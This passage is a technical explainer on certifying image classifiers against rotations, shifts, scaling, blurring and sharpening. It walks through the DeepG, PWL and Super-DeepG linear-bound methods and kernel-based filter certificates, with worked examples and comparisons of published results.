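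Cutting the split into sixteen equal pieces reduces the allowance to 0.135. In the middle of the range, where f is around −0.2, the bound is now negative, so those pieces contain no violation and the search can drop them. Near the ends, where the line crosses the curve, DeepG has to keep cutting. Because it cuts finely only where the line is close to being violated, the search takes far less computation than cutting the entire range equally finely. DeepG's own slope bounds are usually tighter than this crude one because they use the actual differences between neighbouring pixels, which are all zero in a uniformly black or white area.

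Balunović and colleagues sped up the search in two ways. First, if the slope range for a parameter contains only positive or only negative numbers, f only rises or only falls in that direction, so its maximum must lie on one face of the box. DeepG then keeps only that face, which is a single point when there is one parameter. Second, when there are several parameters, DeepG chooses which edge of a box to cut by weighting each edge's length by the slope bound for that parameter, which accounts for how much the edge adds to the allowance. The usual rule is to cut the longest edge, but lengths are hard to compare when one edge is a range of angles and another a range of brightness changes.

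### Lowering the line

For the pixel at (5, 1), Balunović and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.02 and found v = 0.08. The true worst violation is thus at most 0.10, and lowering the line by that amount makes it sound:

1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 − 0.90φ = 0.97 − 0.90φ

At 45 degrees the new line has the value 0.26, below the pixel's 0.30. The slope doesn't change, so the line also drops where it was already sound. At 0.4 radians, the gap between the line and the pixel's value grows from 0.21 to 0.31. A single angle where the original line is too high therefore loosens the bound across the whole split. DeepG would turn even a badly chosen line into a valid bound, but a low one, so the initial fit affects precision but not soundness.

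The linear bounds are still much tighter than any interval. Over the split, the pixel's value ranges from 0.30 to at least 0.98, so even the tightest interval would be at least 0.68 wide. The average gap between the shifted lower line and the fitted upper line is about 0.31, and shifting the upper line as well would widen it slightly.

### What the optimality theorem promises

Balunović and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. They prove that, for any δ > 0 and with enough samples, the average gap of DeepG's lower bound exceeds the smallest average gap possible for any sound linear lower bound on the same split by less than δ + ε, with high probability. The same holds for the upper bound.

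"With high probability" applies only to tightness. If the samples are unlucky, the initial line is poor, and the search finds a large violation and lowers the line a long way. The resulting line is loose but still sound, because the search is deterministic and covers every parameter value in the split. Unlike DeepG, some methods give certificates that are only probably correct.

The theorem does not specify how many samples are enough for a particular image, but in practice a few may be. In the worked example, the sound line 0.97 − 0.90φ is about 0.62 at the centre of the split. No sound line can exceed 0.65 there, since it can be at most 1 at one end of the split and 0.30 at the other. The average gap with five samples is therefore within about 0.03 of the best possible, and the tolerance accounts for 0.02 of that difference.

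The theorem guarantees that the bounds converge to the best straight lines, not to the pixel's true values. If the pixel's value curves sharply within a split, a gap remains between the curve and any straight line. Only smaller splits, or bounds made of several lines as in the method by Batten and colleagues, can narrow it. The theorem's measure of the gap also treats each pixel separately and weights every angle in the split equally. A proof may require precision at one particular angle, or in the few pixels that distinguish a 3 from an 8, so the line that is best on average may not be the best for that proof.

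### Why one bound for the whole transformation is tighter

One could also use linear bounds in the way that the interval methods use intervals, by bounding each operation in turn and combining the results. To see what this loses, take an all-white part of an image and shift it right by a and up by b, where each can be anything from 0 to 1 pixel. Each new pixel mixes four source pixels with these weights:

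(1 − a)(1 − b), a(1 − b), (1 − a)b and ab

As in the earlier all-white example, the new pixel is always white.

An analysis that works operation by operation has to bound each product before adding them. The product ab is 0 when a = 0 and b = 1, and when a = 1 and b = 0. A linear lower bound can't exceed 0 at either point, so it can't exceed 0 halfway between them, at a = b = 0.5, where the true product is 0.25. A linear upper bound must be at least 0 at a = b = 0 and at least 1 at a = b = 1, so it is at least 0.5 at the same midpoint. By symmetry, the other three products have the same limits there. However the individual bounds are chosen, adding them gives a lower bound of at most 0 and an upper bound of at least 2 at the midpoint, for a pixel that is always exactly 1.

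DeepG computes the finished pixel at each sample instead of bounding the products separately. It gets 1 every time and fits the constant function 1. The slopes are all zero, so the search for violations ends immediately without finding any, and the final bounds are 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The errors of the four weights cancel before DeepG computes any bound, whereas they add up in the operation-by-operation analysis. Each further operation, such as a second geometric change, could make that analysis even less precise.

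Linear bounds on the whole transformation are still somewhat imprecise. If only the source pixel with weight ab is white and the other three are black, the new pixel's value is ab. The best linear bounds at the midpoint are 0 and 0.5, and DeepG can't improve on them. This gap arises because the surface is curved, and it shrinks quickly as the splits get smaller. Halving the range of both shifts reduces the gap from 0.5 to 0.125, while the best interval for ab only narrows from a width of 1 to an average of 0.5.

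Halving a split generally cuts the gap between linear bounds to about a quarter where the pixel's curve is smooth, but only to about half at a kink. Interval widths only halve in either case. This helps explain why DeepG can work with wide splits. In the MNIST test with rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG used 6-degree splits, while the interval-based FGV used quarter-degree splits on a network trained for it.

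Balunović and colleagues also tested the alternative of bounding each operation. They extended DeepPoly with linear bounds for the additions and multiplications that geometric transformations use, and compared the result with interval bounds and with DeepG. The table gives the share of images each method certified:

| Change | Intervals | Linear bounds per operation | DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, up to 0.25 pixels | 0% | 14% | 90% |
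| Scaling, up to 4% | 0% | 23% | 75% |
| Shearing, up to 10% | 0% | 12% | 38% |

Linear bounds on single operations certify some images that intervals cannot. Bounding the whole transformation at once gives a larger gain, raising the share of images certified against translation from 14% to 90%. The paper labels the single-operation method "Polyhedra", although it uses DeepPoly's more restricted form.

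### The 2019 results

The paper's main comparison covers ten combinations of dataset and transformation, using MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small grey-scale pictures of clothing. For each combination, Balunović and colleagues drew 100 random test images and discarded those that the network misclassified before any change. The percentages are calculated from the remaining images.

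The networks were small and convolutional, with three layers and 9,618 neurons for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and four layers and 45,216 neurons for CIFAR-10. Balunović and colleagues trained a separate network for each row of the table, using randomly transformed images and images with adversarial pixel noise to make the network easier to certify.

Both methods used the same splits and passed their bounds to DeepPoly. For the interval results, Balunović and colleagues extended Singh and colleagues' method from rotation to the other changes and let it use enough pieces to take roughly as long as DeepG. They also ran a simple attack that tried 100 random versions of each image. An image counts as "left open" here if DeepG didn't certify it and the attack found no error.

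| Dataset and change | Error found by attack | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: rotation ±30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% | 12% |
| MNIST: translation ±2 pixels both ways | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% | 22% |
| MNIST: scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% | 66% |
| MNIST: shearing ±2%, rotation ±2°, scaling ±2%, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.001 | 0% | 1.0% | 72.0% | 28% |
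| Fashion-MNIST: scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% | 18% |
| Fashion-MNIST: rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% | 25% |
| Fashion-MNIST: scaling ±3%, rotation ±3°, shearing ±2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 56.6% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10: rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% | 40% |
| CIFAR-10: scaling ±1%, rotation ±1°, contrast ±1%, brightness ±0.001 | 3.8% | 0% | 54.4% | 42% |

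Intervals certify some images when there is a single parameter, but at most 3.5% when there are two or more. DeepG also certifies fewer images for most combinations of parameters, although the number of parameters is not the only cause. It certified 72% of the MNIST images with five parameters in narrow ranges but only 34% with four parameters in wider ranges. The networks differ from row to row, so part of this difference may come from training.

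The number of splits also varied. Batten and colleagues give ten for the MNIST rotation and four for rotation combined with shearing on CIFAR-10, where each of the two ranges is cut in half. Cutting every range into n parts produces n² pieces for two parameters and n⁵ for five, so fine splitting soon takes a lot of computation when changes are combined.

The certified rate was 87.8% of correctly classified images on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but more images remained undecided on MNIST. There, 86 of 98 images were certified and the attack found no errors, so it is unclear whether the other 12 failed because the network misclassifies some rotations or because the bounds are too loose. On CIFAR-10, 65 of 74 images were certified and the attack found errors on eight more, which left one undecided. The CIFAR-10 certified rate falls to 65% when measured against all 100 images, because the network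 misclassified about a quarter of them before any rotation.

Cohen and colleagues later reran DeepG on the same type of network with the same 6-degree splits and again certified 86 MNIST images. With 1-degree splits, DeepG certified all 98 that the network classified correctly. The network was therefore right about these images at every angle, and the proofs for the other 12 had failed only because the wider splits made the analysis too imprecise. Time per image rose from 48 to 211 seconds on their processor.

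### How much precision is worth computing

The number of samples and the tolerance ε also affect both precision and cost. Balunović and colleagues varied them for rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%. They measured the average distance between the lower and upper bounds, the certified rate and the time for computing the bounds:

| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between bounds | Certified | Time |
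|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

The first two rows differ only in tolerance. A tolerance of 0.1 can loosen each bound by up to a tenth of the scale from black to white, which is too much for many proofs, and reducing it to 0.01 takes hardly any extra time. The last row takes almost forty times as long as the second but certifies only 1.7 percentage points more. The distance between the bounds levels off near 0.005, as expected if the remaining gap comes from the bending of the pixel curves.

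DeepG nevertheless required a lot of computation for its time. For each pixel and split, it solves one linear program for the lower bound and one for the upper bound, and runs a branch-and-bound search for each. An MNIST image with ten splits therefore needs 784 × 10 × 2, or 15,680, linear programs and the same number of searches. In the reviews published by NeurIPS (2019), one referee considered this amount of computation extremely high. The referee asked whether it would be better to accept a looser shift, skip most of the search, and use the time for smaller splits whenever the verifier failed. The referee noted that a split at 22.5 degrees in the worked example would greatly reduce the area between the two lines.

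Balunović and colleagues replied that running the verifier takes much longer than computing the bounds, and the referee accepted this as a reason to make the bounds as tight as possible first. Each additional split requires another verifier run, and the verifier did take most of the time on their largest networks. For small networks, the later run with 1-degree splits supports the referee's idea that smaller splits can be worthwhile, since it certified all 12 images that 6-degree splits had missed.

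## Tighter and faster linear bounds

DeepG bounds each pixel's curve with one straight line below and one above, and it is slow to find them. Two later methods each address one of these weaknesses. PWL (piecewise linear), which Batten and colleagues published in 2024, bounds each pixel with several lines. Super-DeepG, which Cohen and colleagues released in April 2026, keeps one line per side but finds it with fixed formulas that a GPU can apply to all pixels at once.

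### Several lines on one side

Suppose a pixel is white at both ends of a split and black in the middle, so that its value is |t| as a parameter t runs from −1 to 1. No single lower line does better than 0, and no upper line does better than 1. Together they allow any shade at any t. PWL can use two lower lines, t and −t, and require the pixel's value to be at or above both. The higher of the two always equals |t|, which halves the area between the bounds.

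With q lines on each side, the bounds for a pixel value I(κ) are

max(w₁·κ + b₁, …, w_q·κ + b_q) ≤ I(κ) ≤ min(w′₁·κ + b′₁, …, w′_q·κ + b′_q)

The region between such bounds is always convex, meaning that it contains the straight segment between any two of its points, and this limits how much extra lines can tighten it. In the example, the pixel is white at t = −1 and at t = 1. However many upper lines are used, the region must therefore also allow white at t = 0, where the pixel is black. Cutting the split in two at t = 0 would make a single line exact on each half.

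As the number of lines grows, PWL's bounds approach the convex hull of the curve, the smallest convex region that contains it. Batten and colleagues found that two lines help most when the curve has one sharp turn, as in the example. If the curve has many turns, both lines must stay outside all of them and end up with nearly the same slope.

Finding the best q lines together is hard because the range where each line is tightest depends on all the others. PWL therefore fixes q sub-ranges in advance and solves one linear program for each. Each program minimises its line's average gap to the samples in its sub-range, while keeping the line on the correct side of every sample in the split. Batten and colleagues prove that some choice of sub-ranges gives the best possible lines for the samples. Finding that choice is infeasible, so they use two sub-ranges chosen by a rule of thumb. For an upper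 bound, PWL first fits single lines as DeepG does, then divides the split at the sample furthest above the lower line.

In DeepG's worked example, with five samples of one pixel, that sample is at 0.4 radians. The single upper line, 1.02 − 0.25φ, passes through the samples at 0.2 and 0.4 but is about 0.4 above the one at 0.7. If the two sub-ranges meet at 0.4, the first program returns the same line, and the second returns 1.665 − 1.75φ, which passes through the samples at 0.5 and 0.7. Taking the lower of the two lines at each angle gives a bound that touches four of the five samples, and the average gap between bound and samples falls from 0.105 to 0.003. A second lower line would not help, because the samples bulge upwards and the single lower line already follows the bottom of their convex hull.

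The new lines still need DeepG's correction because, at 45 degrees, the second upper line gives 0.29 while the pixel's value is 0.30. PWL searches for each line's worst violation only where that line is the tighter one, so the search takes about as long as for a single line.

### Why PWL uses a mixed-integer solver

DeepPoly can't make full use of these bounds. Its back-substitution replaces each pixel with one line, so it can use only one of the two. Trying every combination of choices for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image is impossible. A linear program solver can enforce any number of inequalities per pixel together.

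The remaining difficulty is the network itself, since a ReLU is not linear. Batten and colleagues pass their bounds to VENUS, a verifier that uses mixed-integer linear programming (MILP), in which some variables may take only whole-number values. Take a ReLU with input x in [−1, 2] and output y. A switch z, which must be 0 or 1, describes it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ 2z, y ≤ x + 1 − z

These inequalities force y = x when z = 1 and y = 0 when z = 0. If z could take any value from 0 to 1, they would describe the triangle from the first section, which has two lower lines and one upper line.

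The whole-number variables are therefore needed only for the ReLUs, because the pixel bounds form a convex set. A linear program without these variables could also use PWL's bounds, but it would be incomplete. Durand and colleagues chose VENUS because no other baseline offered complete verification with piecewise-linear bounds. Complete verification takes longer because every ReLU whose input may be positive or negative can double the number of cases.

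Batten and colleagues argue that PWL saves time overall because extra lines require only a few more small linear programs, while each extra split requires another verifier run.

### What the extra lines gained

Batten and colleagues tested this on 50 random MNIST images without cutting the range at all. They gave VENUS 30 minutes per image, once with single lines and once with PWL's. The results for a network with two convolutional layers were:

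| Change | Certified, single lines | Certified, PWL | Average time, single lines | Average time, PWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, 10° | 20% | 48% | 1,447 s | 1,044 s |
| Shearing, factor 0.2 | 18% | 50% | 1,548 s | 1,044 s |
| Scaling, factor 1.3 | 0% | 10% | 1,750 s | 1,663 s |
| Translation, parameter 0.15 | 0% | 32% | 1,767 s | 1,397 s |

VENUS finished sooner on average despite handling more inequalities, because the tighter set let it settle more images before the time limit.

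On a six-layer fully connected network, PWL certified at most 2% of the images, but the share with a counterexample rose from 12–26% to 32–78%. Not all such counterexamples can be real transformed images. For shearing on a two-layer network, VENUS reported counterexamples for 80% of the images with single lines, yet it certified 26% with PWL. If both runs used the same 50 images, VENUS certified at least three images with PWL for which it had reported counterexamples with single lines. Those counterexamples must have been images that the looser single-line bounds allowed but that no shear produces.

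Batten and colleagues also repeated two of DeepG's tests, this time cutting the range into splits. The percentages are shares of the correctly classified images:

| Test | DeepG with DeepPoly | Single lines with VENUS | PWL with VENUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 87.8% | 90.8% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±2° and shearing ±2% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 66.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from the verifier. With single lines, VENUS achieved 3.0 of the 5.1 percentage points gained on MNIST and 10.8 of the 11.8 on CIFAR-10, though it was also given the constraint that every pixel stays within its valid range. Batten and colleagues attribute the small effect of the extra lines on CIFAR-10 to the small splits. Most pixel curves are nearly straight over a short enough piece of the parameter range, so a second line barely tightens the bounds.

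### A faster and corrected PWL

Durand and colleagues re-implemented PWL in 2026, as a step towards certifying against camera movement. They first checked that their version matched the original bit for bit at several stages, then made five changes:

- They corrected half-pixel offsets in the slope calculation.
- They added parameter values that the original had left out when looking for the steepest slope.
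- They cut the range in half from the first step of the search for violations.
- They used two lines on both sides, where the original made only one side piecewise.
- They processed pixels in parallel.

They also changed how the search bounds the violation f between two parameter values κ₁ and κ₂. DeepG starts from the value of f at the centre of a piece. Durand and colleagues start from its values at the two ends. If f can't change faster than L, then f(κ) is at most f(κ₁) + L(κ − κ₁) and also at most f(κ₂) + L(κ₂ − κ). Averaging the two limits gives

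f(κ) ≤ ½ (f(κ₁) + f(κ₂) + L(κ₂ − κ₁))

The allowance for steepness, half of L times the width, is the same as before.

They compared the two versions on ordinary image rotation. All values are averages, and the times are for computing one image's bounds:

| Rotation and dataset | Area between bounds, PWL → new | Search steps, PWL → new | Time, PWL → new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°, MNIST | 0.00948 → 0.00942 | 124.0 → 17.5 | 87.6 s → 7.0 s |
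| 5°, CIFAR-10 | 0.01094 → 0.01083 | 124.0 → 35.5 | 910.3 s → 98.7 s |
| 20°, MNIST | 0.0933 → 0.0881 | 137.0 → 72.5 | 90.3 s → 36.2 s |
| 20°, CIFAR-10 | 0.151 → 0.140 | 124.2 → 90.5 | 891.0 s → 530.9 s |

At 5 degrees, the new version is 9 to 13 times faster, but its bounds are at most 1% tighter. At 20 degrees, where the curves bend more, the area shrinks by 6% to 7%, and the speed-up drops to 1.7 to 2.5 times. With the number of search steps held fixed, the new version still takes 53% to 85% less time, which Durand and colleagues attribute to processing pixels in parallel.

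A single set of bounds also loosens quickly as the range of rotation widens. Over a range four times as wide, the area between the bounds is 9 to 14 times as large. Splitting a 20-degree range into four 5-degree ranges would therefore reduce the total area to roughly half or less, a far larger improvement than adding the second line brings.

In April 2026, Durand and colleagues corrected a more serious error in the PWL code. The violation is the difference between a line and the pixel's curve, so any limit on how fast it changes must account for both slopes, but the code had left out the line's. In the worked example from DeepG, the omission would lower the limit from 5.5 to 4.6 per radian. A limit that is too low can stop the search before it finds the worst violation, and the resulting bound may be unsound. Super-DeepG takes its slope limits from PWL's code, and Cohen and colleagues do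 not say whether their copy includes the correction.

### Fitting the line without a solver

Super-DeepG goes back to one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound per pixel. It aims to remove the two parts of DeepG that run poorly on a GPU: the linear program for each pixel, and a search in which each step depends on the last and some pixels need many more steps than others.

Let the samples be at θ₁, …, θ_P, with pixel values y₁, …, y_P. The linear program is unnecessary because an optimal lower line must touch at least one sample. Otherwise, raising the line would shrink every gap.

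Super-DeepG tries each sample in turn as that point. A line through sample p has the form y_p + a(θ − θ_p), which leaves only the slope a to find. Write s_k for the slope from sample p to another sample k:

s_k = (y_k − y_p) / (θ_k − θ_p)

To stay on or below a sample to the right of p, the line can't climb faster than s_k, so a ≤ s_k. To stay on or below a sample to the left, it needs a ≥ s_k. The slope must therefore satisfy

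largest s_k on the left ≤ a ≤ smallest s_k on the right

If no number lies between these limits, no valid line passes through sample p.

The objective decides which end of the permitted range to take. With θ̄ and ȳ as the averages of the sampled angles and pixel values, the average gap is

(ȳ − y_p) − a(θ̄ − θ_p)

If θ_p is smaller than θ̄, a larger slope reduces the gap, so the best choice is the smallest s_k on the right. If θ_p is larger than θ̄, a smaller slope reduces the gap, so the best choice is the largest s_k on the left. If the two are equal, every permitted slope gives the same gap. Cohen and colleagues swap the choices for the first two cases, apparently by mistake. For the leftmost sample, their printed rule would use the largest slope on the left, where there are no samples.

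On the five samples from DeepG's example, whose average angle is 0.38, the limits on the slope are:

| Sample the line touches | Largest slope on the left | Smallest slope on the right | Valid line? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.98) | none | −0.90 | Yes |
| (0.2, 0.97) | −0.10 | −1.06 | No |
| (0.4, 0.92) | −0.20 | −1.60 | No |
| (0.5, 0.79) | −0.475 | −1.75 | No |
| (0.7, 0.44) | −0.90 | none | Yes |

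The line through (0.1, 0.98) has slope −0.90, so it is 1.07 − 0.90φ. The last sample gives the same line. Balunović and colleagues also obtained it from the linear program, and its average gap is 0.092.

The calculation uses only subtractions, divisions and comparisons, in the same order for every pixel, so a GPU can process all pixels at once. It also works for several parameters, but the number of candidate bounds grows. With d parameters, some optimal bound passes through d + 1 samples. Super-DeepG computes the bound through every group of d + 1 samples, discards those that pass above any sample and keeps the best. For translation, which has two parameters, ten samples give 120 groups and a thousand samples give about 166 million.

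### A grid in place of the search

To make the line sound, Super-DeepG still needs a limit on its worst violation. It divides the split into N equal cells and computes the violation f at the centre c_i of every cell. No point is further than half a cell from a centre, so if R is the width of the split and L limits the slope of f,

worst violation ≤ max f(c_i) + L·R/(2N)

The last term plays the part of DeepG's tolerance ε. Making it no larger than ε requires

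N ≥ L·R/(2ε)

The split in the worked example is 0.785 radians wide, with a slope limit of 5.5 and a tolerance of 0.02, so 108 cells are enough. Most of the grid's points fall in the middle of the split, which DeepG's search would quickly drop. But the 108 calculations are independent, so a GPU can do them all in one pass. Super-DeepG also computes a separate slope limit for each cell, which tightens the result where the curve is flat.

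The grid grows quickly when changes are combined, because dividing each of d parameters into N parts produces N^d cells. With 100 divisions per parameter, two parameters need 10,000 cells and five need ten billion. Cohen and colleagues tested rotation, scaling and shearing one at a time, and also tested translation. They did not repeat DeepG's tests with four or five parameters.

### How Super-DeepG compares with DeepG

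Cohen and colleagues ran both methods on networks from the DeepG paper, using the same splits and an N large enough to match DeepG's tolerance. The certified rates are shares of the first 100 test images, including any that the network misclassifies before the change. The times cover the whole certification of an image, including the network verifier.

| Change | Split | Certified, DeepG | Certified, Super-DeepG | Time, DeepG | Time, Super-DeepG |
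|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | whole range | 98% | 99% | 4.25 s | 0.16 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shearing ±2% | whole range | 98% | 100% | 4.30 s | 0.16 s |
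| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 2% | 69% | 69% | 278.29 s | 0.71 s |
| MNIST, translation ±1 pixel both ways | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |

Super-DeepG never certified fewer images than DeepG. The finer grid may explain why it sometimes certified more. Cohen and colleagues set N by the steepest slope limit of any pixel in the test images, so most pixels got a smaller allowance than the tolerance required. The two methods also used different network verifiers, CROWN for Super-DeepG and DeepPoly for DeepG, so the image bounds may not explain the whole difference.

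The speed-up ranges from about 27 to 526 times, but it reflects both the method and the hardware. Super-DeepG ran on an Nvidia V100 GPU. DeepG, which can't use a GPU for its image bounds, ran on an older 20-core Intel processor inside a software container, and Cohen and colleagues note that it was slower there than in the original paper. They measured 48 seconds per image for DeepG on MNIST rotations with 6-degree splits, while Yang and colleagues had measured 19 seconds for the same rotations on their own machine. Cohen and colleagues give no time for Super-DeepG on a CPU, so the gain from the new formulas alone is unknown, although those formulas are what allow it to use a GPU.

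Some of the remaining time was unnecessary. In the table, the MNIST rotation takes longer with 6-degree splits than with 1-degree splits, despite having only a sixth as many. The 6-degree run used 1,000 samples and 14,500 grid cells per split, while the 1-degree run used 10 samples and about 250 cells. With 10 samples, the 6-degree run still certified 86% in 0.13 seconds, and the CIFAR-10 rotation still reached 65% in 1.90 seconds. Cohen and colleagues found no major improvement beyond 10 samples on MNIST, even with these wide splits. Increasing the number of cells from 250 to 25,000 also helped very little, and smaller splits had a much larger effect. The initial fit significantly improved precision in their experiments, so it is still worth making.

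### More lines or smaller splits

Cohen and colleagues could not run PWL because it depends on a MILP verifier, so they compared their results with PWL's published results for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees. The network classifies 98 of the 100 images correctly before rotation.

| Method | Split | Samples | Grid cells | Images certified | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWL | 6° | – | – | 91 | 28.3 s |
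| Super-DeepG | 6° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 86 | 1.14 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 1,000 | 14,500 | 98 | 8.54 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 10 | 250 | 98 | 0.40 s |

With 6-degree splits, PWL proves five more images, thanks to its extra lines and its complete solver. With 1-degree splits, Super-DeepG proves all 98 with one line per side and an incomplete verifier. PWL's time was measured on a CPU, so the differences in time again reflect hardware as well as method, but the certified rates do not depend on speed. Super-DeepG needs 60 verifier runs per image to cover the range, while PWL needs ten. CROWN is fast enough on this small network to make the extra runs worthwhile. Batten and colleagues designed PWL for cases where a single run of a complete solver can take many minutes, which limits how finely the range can be split.

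## Bounding blurred and sharpened images

Blurring and sharpening mix each pixel with the pixels around it, without moving the image's content. If the mixing weights are known and only the strength of the filter varies, the filtered images lie on a straight line through pixel space. A verifier can take exactly that line as its input, without the image bounds that rotation needs. It needs such bounds again when the weights themselves may vary.

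### Filters and kernels

A filter computes each new pixel as a weighted sum of the old pixel and its neighbours. The weights form a kernel, a small grid of numbers that the filter centres on every pixel in turn. This operation is convolution, which convolutional networks also perform in their layers, with kernels learned from data. For an image I and a kernel K,

(I ∗ K)(i, j) = Σ I(i + k, j + l) · K(k, l)

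The sum runs over all positions (k, l) in the kernel, counted from its centre. In a colour image, the same kernel filters the red, green and blue values separately. Four 3 × 3 kernels matter here:

| Kernel | Centre weight | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (no change) | 1 | All 0 |
| Box blur | 1/9 | All 1/9 |
| Motion blur at 45° | 1/3 | 1/3 at the top right and bottom left, 0 elsewhere |
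| Sharpening | 2 | −1/4 for the four direct neighbours, 0 in the corners |

The weights of each kernel add up to 1, so a uniformly grey area keeps its shade. Motion blur averages pixels along a line, as camera shake does during an exposure. The sharpening kernel doubles each pixel's value and subtracts the average of its four direct neighbours, which exaggerates its difference from that average.

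A certificate against filtering can cover either every kernel of a given size or one known kernel at every strength up to some limit. This choice affects the certified rate much more than the choice of verifier does.

### Any kernel of a given size

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, tried to certify networks against all kernels of a given size at once. Whatever the kernel's weights, they bound each pixel by the smallest and largest values within the kernel's reach, leaving out positions beyond the edge of the image. They then use DeepPoly to check the network on the resulting box, in which every pixel varies independently.

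The experiments used five MNIST networks and four CIFAR-10 networks. One network for each dataset was convolutional (13,798 units for MNIST and 53,938 for CIFAR-10), and the others were fully connected, with three to nine layers. The test images were 50 digits and 100 photographs. The kernels extended one to nine pixels from the center in each direction, giving sizes from 3 × 3 to 19 × 19.

No network was certified on more than 30% of the images it classified correctly. The convolutional MNIST network reached 30% with 3 × 3 kernels and had a higher certified rate than the fully connected networks for kernels up to about 13 × 13.

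The bound is sound only if no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The new pixel is then a weighted average, which can't lie outside the range of the values being averaged. Mziou-Sallami and Adjed present the method as covering filters in general, including image enhancement, but it fails for sharpening. Take a pixel with value 0.6 whose neighbours all have the value 0.4. The bound puts the filtered pixel between 0.4 and 0.6. A common strong sharpening kernel has a centre weight of 5 and weights of −1 for the four direct neighbours, and it gives

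5 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 1.4

Clipping reduces this to 1, which is still far above the bound. The milder sharpening kernel in the table gives 0.8, also outside the bound.

Requiring every weight to lie between 0 and 1 isn't enough either. A kernel with nine weights of 0.5 turns a uniform grey of 0.4 into 1.8, while the bound allows only 0.4.

The bound is unsound at the edges of the image if the filter pads the image with black. Box blur then turns the corner pixel of an all-white image into 4/9, because five of the nine positions lie outside the image, but the bound leaves those positions out and allows only the value 1. The bound is sound at the edges if the filter repeats the border pixels. The choice of padding makes no difference for digits on a black background, but it does for photographs.

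For ordinary blurs, the bound is sound but very loose, because the box allows a different kernel for each pixel, while a filter applies one kernel to the whole image. A pixel reaches its minimum when the kernel has a single weight of 1 at the position of its darkest neighbour.

If a digit's pen strokes are thin enough that every 3 × 3 block of the image contains at least one black pixel, the lower bound is black everywhere and the box includes a blank image. The network gives the blank image only one label, so of these images, a verifier can certify only those with that label. With larger kernels, more images meet this condition. A 13 × 13 neighbourhood in an MNIST image almost always includes some background, so at that size hardly any certificates are possible for the other nine digits, however good the network or the verifier.

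A kernel whose only nonzero weight is an off-centre 1 copies a neighbour into each pixel, which shifts the whole image. Certifying against all 9 × 9 kernels is therefore difficult partly because the certificate has to cover shifts of up to four pixels in each direction, as well as every blur.

### One known kernel at varying strength

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, fix the kernel and let only its strength vary. Their strength parameter z runs from 0, where the kernel is the identity, to 1, where it is the full blur or sharpening kernel P. In between, every weight changes linearly:

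P(z) = A·z + B

B is the identity kernel, and A is P minus the identity. For the 3 × 3 motion blur at 45°, the centre weight is 1 − (2/3)z and the two other weights on the diagonal are z/3. They still add up to 1 at every strength. The same construction works for any odd size s, and the 2024 preprint of the paper derives the general formulas for box blur and sharpening:

| Kernel of size s × s | Centre weight | Other non-zero weights |
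|---|---|---|
| Box blur | 1 − (1 − 1/s²)z | z/s² at every other position |
| Motion blur | 1 − (1 − 1/s)z | z/s along the line of movement |
| Sharpening | 1 + z | −z/q at q positions in a diamond around the centre |

The number q is 4, 12, 24 and 40 for sizes 3, 5, 7 and 9. Even sizes have no central pixel, so they have no exact identity kernel. Averaging the four middle pixels comes closest, but it visibly blurs a small image.

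Convolution multiplies pixels by weights and adds the products. When the image is fixed, the result is therefore linear in the weights, and the weights are linear in z:

I ∗ P(z) = (I ∗ A)·z + I ∗ B = I + z·(I ∗ P − I)

The filtered image is a weighted average of the original and the fully filtered image. Two ordinary convolutions, I ∗ A and I ∗ B, are enough to encode it for a verifier. Brückner and Lomuscio put one linear layer in front of the network, with the filter strength z as its only input, I ∗ A as its weights and I ∗ B as its biases. Each image needs its own layer because the weights and biases depend on the image. With m strength parameters, the construction takes m + 1 convolutions, and the layer has m inputs.

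A single row of pixels shows what this encoding preserves. Take the values 0.2, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, and blur along the row with three equal weights. The second pixel goes from 0.9 to the average of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.4, which is 0.5. The third goes from 0.4 to the average of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, which is 0.6. At strength z their values are

b(z) = 0.9 − 0.4z and c(z) = 0.4 + 0.2z

Suppose the network's first layer computes b + 2c. The z terms cancel, so the result is 1.7 at every strength. Other ways of describing the blurred row give wider ranges:

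| Description of the blurred pixels | Range of b + 2c |
|---|---|
| Known kernel, with z as the input | Exactly 1.7 |
| Known kernel, with a separate interval for each pixel | 1.3 to 2.1 |
| Any three non-negative weights adding up to 1, the same for both pixels | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| Smallest and largest neighbour, separately for each pixel | 1.0 to 2.7 |

The last range is almost three times as wide as the true range for arbitrary blur kernels, which is 1.4 to 2.0. The excess comes entirely from treating the two pixels separately.

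### Why this is easier than rotation

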